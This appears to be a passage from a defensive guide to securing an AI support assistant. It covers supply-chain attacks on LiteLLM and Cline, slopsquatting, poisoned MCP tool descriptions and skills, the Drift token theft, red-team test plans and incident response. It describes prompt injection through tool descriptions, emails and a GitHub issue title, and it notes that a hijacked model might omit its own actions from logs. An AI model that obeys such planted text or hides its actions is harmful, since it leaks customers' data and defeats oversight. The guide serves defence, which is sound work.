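After the March attack, LiteLLM adopted trusted publishing, in which PyPI accepts a release only from an approved build process that uses short-lived credentials. It also began signing its Docker images. FutureSearch had argued that trusted publishing would have prevented the attack. That is probably right, because the attackers had used a permanent key to bypass the build process.

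On 21 October, an attacker took over LiteLLM's build process. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) traces the attack to a master key that LiteLLM had accidentally published in May. Staff noticed and removed the file containing the key but never revoked the key (Martin, 2026, *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*). In October, the attacker used it to enter an internal system whose logs contained engineers' GitHub tokens. The tokens were there because the system logged whole responses, and LiteLLM had seen Claude Code sometimes include a user's token in a response.

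The attacker had tokens for three engineers' accounts and used one to change the release process and start a release, another to approve it, and the third to delete the records. The altered process fetched code from "Berri-AI/litellm", a copy whose name differed by one hyphen from the genuine "BerriAI/litellm". The packages were malicious but carried valid signatures, according to IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM*. Requiring a second person's approval did not help because the attacker also had that person's token.

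Version 1.107.0 stayed on PyPI for an hour and 44 minutes. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reports that this time the official Docker images were also infected, including the one labelled "latest". The security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads. Within four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials to see which AI models they gave access to.

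### Package names that models invent

In the LiteLLM attacks, criminals altered a package that developers already trusted. Attackers can also publish malware under a package name that a model has invented. Suppose one of the shop's developers asks a coding assistant for a way to read courier tracking codes, and the assistant suggests code that uses a sensibly named package that doesn't exist. Trying to install it would normally fail. But an attacker who has noticed models suggesting that name can register it first and put malware in the package. Security researchers call this "slopsquatting".

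*We Have a Package for You!*, a 2025 USENIX Security paper by Spracklen and colleagues, measured how often models invent package names. The researchers had 16 models generate 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code, then compared the package names with the registries' lists. On average, at least 5.2% of the packages suggested by commercial models and 21.7% of those suggested by open models did not exist. The models invented 205,474 different names.

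An attacker needs an invented package name that models will produce again. The researchers took 500 prompts that had produced such a name and ran each ten more times. The same name reappeared in all ten runs for 43% of the prompts and in none for 39%. An attacker can therefore find promising names by repeatedly asking models ordinary programming questions.

In 2024, Bar Lanyado of Lasso Security tested whether anyone would install a package whose name AI models had invented. He registered an empty package under one frequently invented name, "huggingface-cli", and it was downloaded more than 30,000 times in three months. Automatic copying may explain many of those downloads, but the installation instructions for one of Alibaba's public projects also included the invented name.

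The models in the USENIX study are now old, so its rates should not be taken as estimates for current models. Agents that install packages themselves bring a different risk, because no developer is there to notice an unfamiliar name. Checking that a package exists is not enough, because an attacker may have registered the name. The shop should allow developers and coding agents to install packages only from an approved list, and a person should check the age, publisher and source code of any new package.

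### How MCP servers and skills can attack

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data. An MCP server is a program that provides the tools and a description of each one. An agent skill is a folder of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads when a task calls for them. Attackers can hide malicious code in MCP servers and skills, as they can in any package, but they can also hide malicious instructions in the tool descriptions and the skill's text.

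Suppose the shop connects its assistant to a courier's MCP server so that customers can track parcels. If someone has edited the tool's description to tell the model to include the customer's phone number in every tracking request, the model may obey and send the number to the courier's server. A planted instruction can also affect conversations in which the model never uses the tracking tool, for example by telling the model to use the email tool differently. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang include altered tool manifests, the files that describe tools to a model, among the methods a supply-chain attacker can use.

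Skills are harder to screen because their purpose is to give the model instructions. A classifier that flags instructions in emails would also flag nearly every legitimate skill.

A harmless tool can also turn malicious in a later update. In September 2025, Koi Security reported that this had happened to postmark-mcp, an npm package for sending email through Postmark. The package's publisher had no connection with Postmark. The first 15 versions worked as expected, but version 1.0.16 added a line of code that secretly copied every outgoing email to an address the publisher controlled. Those emails could include password resets, invoices and customers' details.

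Defences against prompt injection would not have detected this attack, because the model's behaviour and the tool's description were both normal. The shop's rule that its own code chooses the recipient of every email would not have prevented it either, because the package added the hidden recipient afterwards. Koi estimated that 300 organisations were affected, assuming that about a fifth of some 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use. The Hacker News reported only 1,643 downloads in total, so the true number of affected organisations could be far lower.

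When an MCP server runs on someone else's computer, its operator can change the code or its tool descriptions without the shop installing anything. The shop can save a hash of each description it approves and disconnect the tool if the text changes. It cannot inspect the remote code, so it should send that server only the data the tool needs.

### How many public skills are malicious

Several groups counted dangerous skills in early 2026, many of them on ClawHub, a public collection for the agent OpenClaw. Koi Security audited ClawHub, and the security company Snyk examined skills from two collections for its *ToxicSkills* report. Two academic papers, *Agent Skills in the Wild* and *Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild*, covered much larger samples.

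| Survey | Skills examined | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi Security | 2,857 | Skills judged malicious | 341 (11.9%) |
| *ToxicSkills* | 3,984 | At least one critical security problem | 534 (13.4%) |
| *ToxicSkills* | 3,984 | Malicious content confirmed by a person | 76 (1.9%) |
| *Agent Skills in the Wild* | 31,132 | At least one vulnerability | 26.1% |
| *Agent Skills in the Wild* | 31,132 | Severe patterns suggesting malicious intent | 5.2% |
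| *Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild* | 98,380 | Malicious behaviour confirmed by testing | 157 (0.16%) |

The share of malicious skills in these surveys ranges from 0.16% to 11.9%. Much of the difference comes from definitions. A skill with a careless script is vulnerable, but its author may mean no harm, and a suspicious pattern is weaker evidence than observed theft. The share also depends on which skills are sampled and when. Koi attributed 335 of its 341 malicious skills to a single campaign, which used them to trick users into installing malware presented as a required program. A collection that one group has just flooded with fakes will have a much higher malicious share than a larger sample or the same collection after a clean-up.

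None of these percentages is the chance that the shop will install a malicious skill, because people don't choose skills at random. The lowest count may miss malware that stayed inactive during testing, and the highest is a poor guide to collections outside the campaign. The counts still show that a public collection can contain hundreds of malicious skills, so a listing is no evidence that a skill is safe.

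### The Drift breach and delegated access

Some components never run on the shop's computers but still have access to its data. For example, businesses use Drift, an AI chat product owned by Salesloft, to talk to potential buyers on their websites. Many connected it to Salesforce, where they keep customer records.

To connect Drift to Salesforce, an employee logs in to Salesforce and approves Drift's request for access. Salesforce issues a delegated access token, which lets Drift read or change certain records on the company's behalf. The employee doesn't have to share a password with Drift, and the company can revoke the token without changing that password. But anyone who copies the token can usually use it without a password or a login code, and one supplier may store tokens for hundreds of customers.

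Between 8 and 18 August 2025, attackers used stolen Drift tokens to copy data from customers' Salesforce accounts, according to Google's threat intelligence team. The tokens gave them access without having to trick the Drift chatbot or find a flaw in Salesforce. They searched the copied records for cloud keys and passwords that would open further systems. Google said more than 700 organisations may have been affected, and that the attackers had also read email in a few Google Workspace accounts connected to Drift. Salesloft's investigation found that the attackers had entered its GitHub account months earlier and later reached Drift's cloud systems, where they took the tokens.

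The attackers copied the text of customer support cases from the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare. People sometimes paste passwords and keys into these cases. Cloudflare found 104 of its own API tokens in the stolen data and replaced them all. The attackers also tried to use Drift's token to get into the login company Okta, but failed because Okta accepted the token only from approved network addresses.

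If the shop gave a help-desk service full access to its inbox and orders database, anyone who stole that service's token could copy every customer's history without sending the assistant a message.

### From inventory to removal

No single precaution would have stopped all these attacks. The table shows what each would have done for a company using the component.

| Precaution | LiteLLM, March | LiteLLM, October | postmark-mcp | Drift |
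|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Finds LiteLLM inside other packages | Finds LiteLLM inside other packages | Finds every copy to remove | Finds the tokens to revoke |
| Pinned version | Stops it | Stops it | Stops it until the next upgrade | No effect |
| Three-day delay | Stops it | Stops it | Probably fails | No effect |
| Review of changes | Stops it if reviewers read the package itself | Could stop it, but the malware was compiled | Stops it | No effect |
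| Separate credentials | Fewer keys to steal | Fewer keys to steal | No effect | Fewer records exposed |
| Restricted network access | Blocks the theft | Probably blocks the theft | No effect | Stops it, as at Okta |
| Prompt removal | Limits use of stolen keys | Limits use of stolen keys | Ends the copying | Protects companies that no longer used Drift |

The inventory should list every package, including those that other packages depend on, and every MCP server, skill and connected service. For each, the shop should record the version, the person responsible, and the data and keys it can access.

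The shop can pin its Python packages with a lock file, which lists every package with its hash. The command "pip freeze" records only names and versions, so PyPI does not count its output as a lock file. For tools in the build system, the shop should pin the hash of the code rather than a version label. A label marked "Immutable" is no safer, because GitHub displayed that badge beside the labels the attackers had moved. Pinning does not protect against an invented package name if the developer pins the attacker's package.

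PyPI recommends waiting, for example three days, before installing a new release. A three-day wait is longer than either LiteLLM attack lasted, since both ended within hours, but the malicious postmark-mcp version was available for about a week before Koi reported it. Waiting helps only if someone else finds the malware in time, and in March a bug that crashed computers helped people find it. Urgent security fixes need an exception, and the shop should read those updates more carefully because they skip the wait.

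Reviewers should compare the new package with both the version already in use and the public source code. In both LiteLLM attacks the official source code was clean, so a reviewer who read only that would have approved the release. For MCP servers and skills, the review must cover every description and instruction, including text that a normal display hides. A small shop can't read all the code in hundreds of packages, which is a good reason to use fewer of them.

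The shop should give every component its own limited keys. If LiteLLM had kept its publishing keys away from the step that ran Trivy, the scanner could not have stolen them. The shop can give its model-routing software one capped key for each provider and keep the database password on another machine. Limits on the assistant's tools don't replace this precaution, because they restrict what the model can request but don't stop a malicious package from reading data on the computer.

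Network rules can restrict the routing software to the model providers' addresses, which would have stopped the March malware from sending stolen data to an unfamiliar server. But data can still leave through services the rules allow. If Trivy's malware could not reach its usual server, it tried to upload the stolen data to the victim's own GitHub account, which many build systems are allowed to contact. In the postmark-mcp case, the copied emails left through Postmark's real service. For connected services, the shop should ask whether it can limit each token to the supplier's network addresses, as Okta did.

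Finally, the shop should remove components it no longer uses and revoke their tokens, because uninstalling a plugin doesn't necessarily cancel its access. If a component turns out to be malicious, staff should do more than delete it. They should disconnect the affected machine, use a different computer to revoke every key that machine could reach, and rebuild it from a clean copy. Until it is rebuilt, they should avoid running Python on it, because the October malware restarted every time Python did. Someone should also confirm that every old key has stopped working, since attackers got another chance when Aqua replaced its keys in stages and when LiteLLM failed to revoke the key it had published.

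## Testing the application and responding to incidents

A defence that worked at launch can stop working when a developer adds a tool or upgrades the model, so the shop has to test the assistant before launch and after every such change. It also has to plan for attacks that still succeed.

### A test plan for the support assistant

| Attack | Test | Evidence of failure | Pass mark | Repeat after |
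|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Plant instructions in emails, help pages, delivery notes and photos | A tool runs at night, or a message goes to an address not on the account | No such action in any run | A new model version, system prompt, tool or data source |
| Prompt injection | Plant text meant to change what the assistant tells customers | The assistant states a false policy | At most 1 run in 100 | The same changes |
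| Abuse | Report cracked kettles from 12 test accounts that share a delivery address | The shop pays the third claim automatically | Staff receive every claim from the third onwards | A change to the refund rules |
| Abuse | Replay last month's genuine claims | The checks hold up honest customers | At most 1 customer in 100 | A change to the fraud checks |
| API | Call every endpoint without a login, then with another customer's login | Private data comes back | The API refuses every call | Every release |
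| API | Send very long requests from one account, then from many | Spending passes 50 cents for one customer or $150 in total | The service stops at both limits | A new model or price |
| Supply chain | Offer the build system an unapproved package, and the server a model file with the wrong hash | Either one loads | The checks block both | A new package, plugin or model |
| Supply chain | Revoke a test key and restore last week's help pages | The old key works, or an answer uses a removed page | The provider rejects the key, and answers use only restored pages | Every three months |

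Tests of rules enforced by code must pass every time, because a single failure means the code has a bug. The model's answers vary from run to run, so the shop has to set a required pass rate and repeat each test many times. NIST's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes tests of a late-2024 model in which five attacks succeeded 57% of the time on average. When the testers tried each attack 25 times, the average rose to 80%. NIST also recommends reporting results separately for each attacker goal, because an average gives sending a harmless email the same weight as stealing a customer's files.

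### Why the test has to cover the deployed system

Testing the model alone would miss data leaks in the application around it. A model can pass every injection test even if an update has removed the ownership check from the order-lookup tool or let the web page load images again. Testing only the model would also miss cases where the application prevents damage, such as when the refund function rejects a hijacked model's request.

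The shop should build a copy of the application with the same code, prompts and settings, but with invented customers, a payment service in test mode and an email tool that delivers only to an internal mailbox. Testers should judge each run by what the application did, because the assistant might write a refusal after it has already sent the email.

Some faults exist only on the live system, such as a missing firewall rule or a plugin with too much access. The shop can look for these with a test account and harmless requests. OWASP's *AI Testing Guide* has separate chapters on testing the application, the model, the infrastructure and the data, so it is useful for finding gaps in the plan.

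### What tools, testers and outsiders find

Automated tools are best at repeating known attacks in many variations and detecting when an old weakness returns. *Securing Your AI Agents Before They Ship* (vsriramdas, 2026) reports that PyRIT, a free Microsoft toolkit, includes more than 53 sets of attack material and more than 70 ways to rewrite a prompt. The user still has to build the testing process around it. Microsoft's *Introducing RAMPART and Clarity* (2026) describes RAMPART, which builds on PyRIT and lets developers run attacks as ordinary software tests whenever they change the code. These tests check which tools an agent called and what resulted. A developer who adds a tool can add its safety test in the same change.

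RAMPART also lets developers run a test many times and set the minimum share of runs that must pass. Microsoft's example requires an action to be safe in at least 80% of runs. That threshold would be far too lenient for any action a stranger can trigger by email.

Promptfoo is another free testing tool. OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it was buying the company behind it, but Promptfoo says the tool will stay open source and keep supporting other companies' models.

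Human testers invent attacks that the tools don't contain. In the NIST tests, the strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. Testers from NIST and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for that model, and the best new attack succeeded 81% of the time on tasks the testers had not used for practice. The new attacks also worked in three other simulated settings. Testers who know the business can also find faults unrelated to prompts, such as a customer being able to collect a refund for a damaged kettle and then return the same kettle for a second refund.

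Outside reviewers can question what the shop's own staff take for granted, such as the assumption that order records contain only the shop's text. They also miss things, as McKinsey's reviewers did for more than two years. Their work is easier to compare when they use a published standard, such as version 1.0 of OWASP's AI Security Verification Standard, a list of numbered requirements. People the shop hasn't hired will also find flaws, so it needs a public address for security reports and a named person who checks it every working day.

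### What to log

Suppose the shop connects its chat to a courier's tracking tool, and a developer skips the check that would disconnect the tool if its description changed. A week later, several customers complain that they received scam texts soon after asking about a parcel. To find out what happened, staff need to see the model's exact inputs, outputs and tool calls.

For every request, the application should record:

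- the text the model received, with the source of each part
- the model's raw output
- every tool call, with its inputs and result, including calls that the code blocked
- the versions of the model, system prompt, tool descriptions and packages
- the account for which the assistant was acting, and the time.

This list largely follows the *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) from the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group. The raw output matters because a model may answer differently when staff rerun the same input. A single request number should link these records to the logs of the database, payment and email services. The application's code should write the logs and keep them where the model can't edit them, because a hijacked model might leave out its own actions.

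With these records, staff could see that the courier tool's description changed on Tuesday and that the model had put a phone number into every tracking request since then. They could also list the affected customers instead of having to warn everyone.

The same logs hold customers' names, addresses and complaints. OWASP's *GenAI Incident Response Guide* (2025) warns that storing prompts for analysis can raise privacy concerns. Logs can also help attackers. For example, someone found engineers' tokens in LiteLLM's stored responses. The shop should remove keys and card numbers before saving the logs, and limit who can open the full text.

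The shop can also keep different records for different periods. It might keep full conversations for 30 days, and versions, tool names, request numbers and hashes of incoming text for a year. A hash lets staff check whether a known malicious email arrived months ago without keeping the email, though it matches only an exact copy. If the shop discovers an attack more than 30 days after it happened, it won't be able to reconstruct everything. Keeping every conversation for a year would avoid that problem, but a thief could then steal a year's worth.

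### Responding to an attack

Developers normally fix a software flaw by finding the faulty code, correcting it and confirming that the same input no longer causes the fault. Microsoft points out that this doesn't work well for a model, because a prompt that causes harm today may produce something different tomorrow, and no single line of code is to blame. A patch also leaves stolen keys working and planted text in place. For the courier tool, the shop should take these steps:

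1. **Stop the tools.** Staff should switch off the tracking tool, or every tool if they don't yet know which one is involved. The chat can still answer general questions. At least two people should have the authority to do this at any hour without asking a manager.
2. **Copy the evidence.** The Coalition for Secure AI recommends taking copies before containing an attack, while the Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre puts stopping the harm first. The shop can follow both, since switching off a tool deletes nothing. It should make the copies before it cleans anything.
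3. **Revoke keys.** This includes the courier's token and any other key the tool could have reached. Staff should test each old key afterwards.
4. **Clean stored text.** Planted instructions can survive in the assistant's memory, the help-page index, saved answers and open conversations.
5. **Roll back.** The shop should restore the last model, package, prompt or tool description that it knows to be good. Monday's copy would do here, but Wednesday's would bring the attack back.
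6. **Replay the attack.** Staff should run the original attack and variations of it on the test copy. If an attack still works 5% of the time, 20 runs in a row will look safe 36% of the time. With 100 runs, that falls to 0.6%.
7. **Tell those affected.** Customers need to know what leaked and which messages to distrust. The courier needs to know that someone altered its tool. Data protection law may also set a short deadline for telling regulators, so the shop should get legal advice on this before an incident.

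The Coalition for Secure AI suggests reviewing an incident within one to two weeks and holding practice exercises every quarter. Teams should also add the attack to the test plan so that they notice if the weakness returns.

### The Cline incident

Cline is a free AI coding assistant with about five million installs. In December 2025, its developers set up an automated handler for issues, the bug reports and requests posted on Cline's public GitHub page. Claude read each new issue and helped sort it. In *Post-mortem*, Cline's own account, Rizwan (2026) explains that anyone with a GitHub account could trigger the handler, and that Claude could run system commands.

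The handler could read Cline's code but not change it, and it held no publishing credentials. However, it shared a cache (stored files that speed up repeated jobs) with the job that published a test version of Cline every night. An attacker who got Claude to run a command could leave altered files in the cache. The nightly job would then load them, giving the attacker access to the credentials for publishing Cline.

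The security researcher Adnan Khan found the flaw and reported it privately. In *Clinejection* (2026), Khan says he tried to reach the company three more times and received only a ticket number.

| Date (times in UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 December 2025 | Cline adds the issue handler |
| 1 January 2026 | Khan reports the flaw |
| 28 January | An unknown account opens an issue with an instruction planted in its title |
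| 31 January to 3 February | The nightly job fails in ways that suggest tampering |
| 9 February | Khan publishes the flaw; Cline removes the handler within 30 minutes and starts replacing credentials |
| 10 February | Someone tells Khan anonymously that stolen credentials still work, and Khan warns Cline |
| 11 February | Cline replies that it has revoked all the old credentials |
| 17 February, 11:26 | Someone publishes version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool on npm with a stolen token |
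| 17 February, 11:40 | The security company StepSecurity flags the release |
| 17 February, 19:23 | Cline publishes a clean version, then marks 2.3.0 as one to avoid and revokes the token |

The bad version was downloaded about 4,000 times in those eight hours, according to *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (Likhith, 2026). Its only change was a line that also installed the AI agent OpenClaw. Rizwan says OpenClaw is legitimate software and posed no security risk, but Likhith considers it dangerous because it can run commands and read files on the user's computer. No evidence has emerged that the attacker used OpenClaw to steal anything, but they could just as easily have used the same token to deliver malware.

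The planted issue probably led to the theft, although nobody has proved it. In *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, Bargury (2026) recovered the deleted issue from a public archive. The issue appeared 12 days before Khan's article, so the article can't have prompted it. Bargury thinks the attacker copied tests that Khan had left in a public repository, and that the release was a demonstration. Khan confirmed that the repository had been public. Researchers who test a flaw before its owner has fixed it should therefore keep their tests private.

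Cline made its worst mistake during its response, when staff deleted the wrong npm token on 9 February and left the exposed one active. They checked a management page that showed no active tokens, but the page didn't list the exposed one. When the warning arrived the next day, Cline relied on that check and on an audit of past releases. The audit was correct, but it couldn't show whether the token still worked. Trying to use the exposed token would have shown this immediately, and Cline now requires this kind of test.

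| What went wrong | What would have prevented it |
|---|---|
| A stranger's text reached an agent that could run commands | The injection test, and removing the command tool |
| The handler could affect the release job through the cache | A test of the deployed system that follows altered files from one job to the next |
| The release job held a permanent publishing token | Short-lived credentials, with the old token revoked |
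| Cline left Khan's report unanswered for 39 days | A named person who reads security reports |
| Staff deleted the wrong token | The key-revocation test |
| The bad release stayed up for eight hours | An alert for unusual releases, sent to someone who can withdraw them at any hour |
| Users installed the release immediately | A three-day wait before installing new versions |

StepSecurity noticed the compromised Cline release within 14 minutes because someone had published it by hand, while earlier releases had come from Cline's automated process. It was then 3:40 a.m. in California, and the clean version didn't appear until after 11 a.m.

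Cline later checked every release from the 58 days between the handler's launch and the attack. A company with only 30 days of logs could have examined just over half of that period.

The attacker opened the planted issue 27 days after Khan's first report. Once Cline decided to remove the handler, the removal took half an hour.
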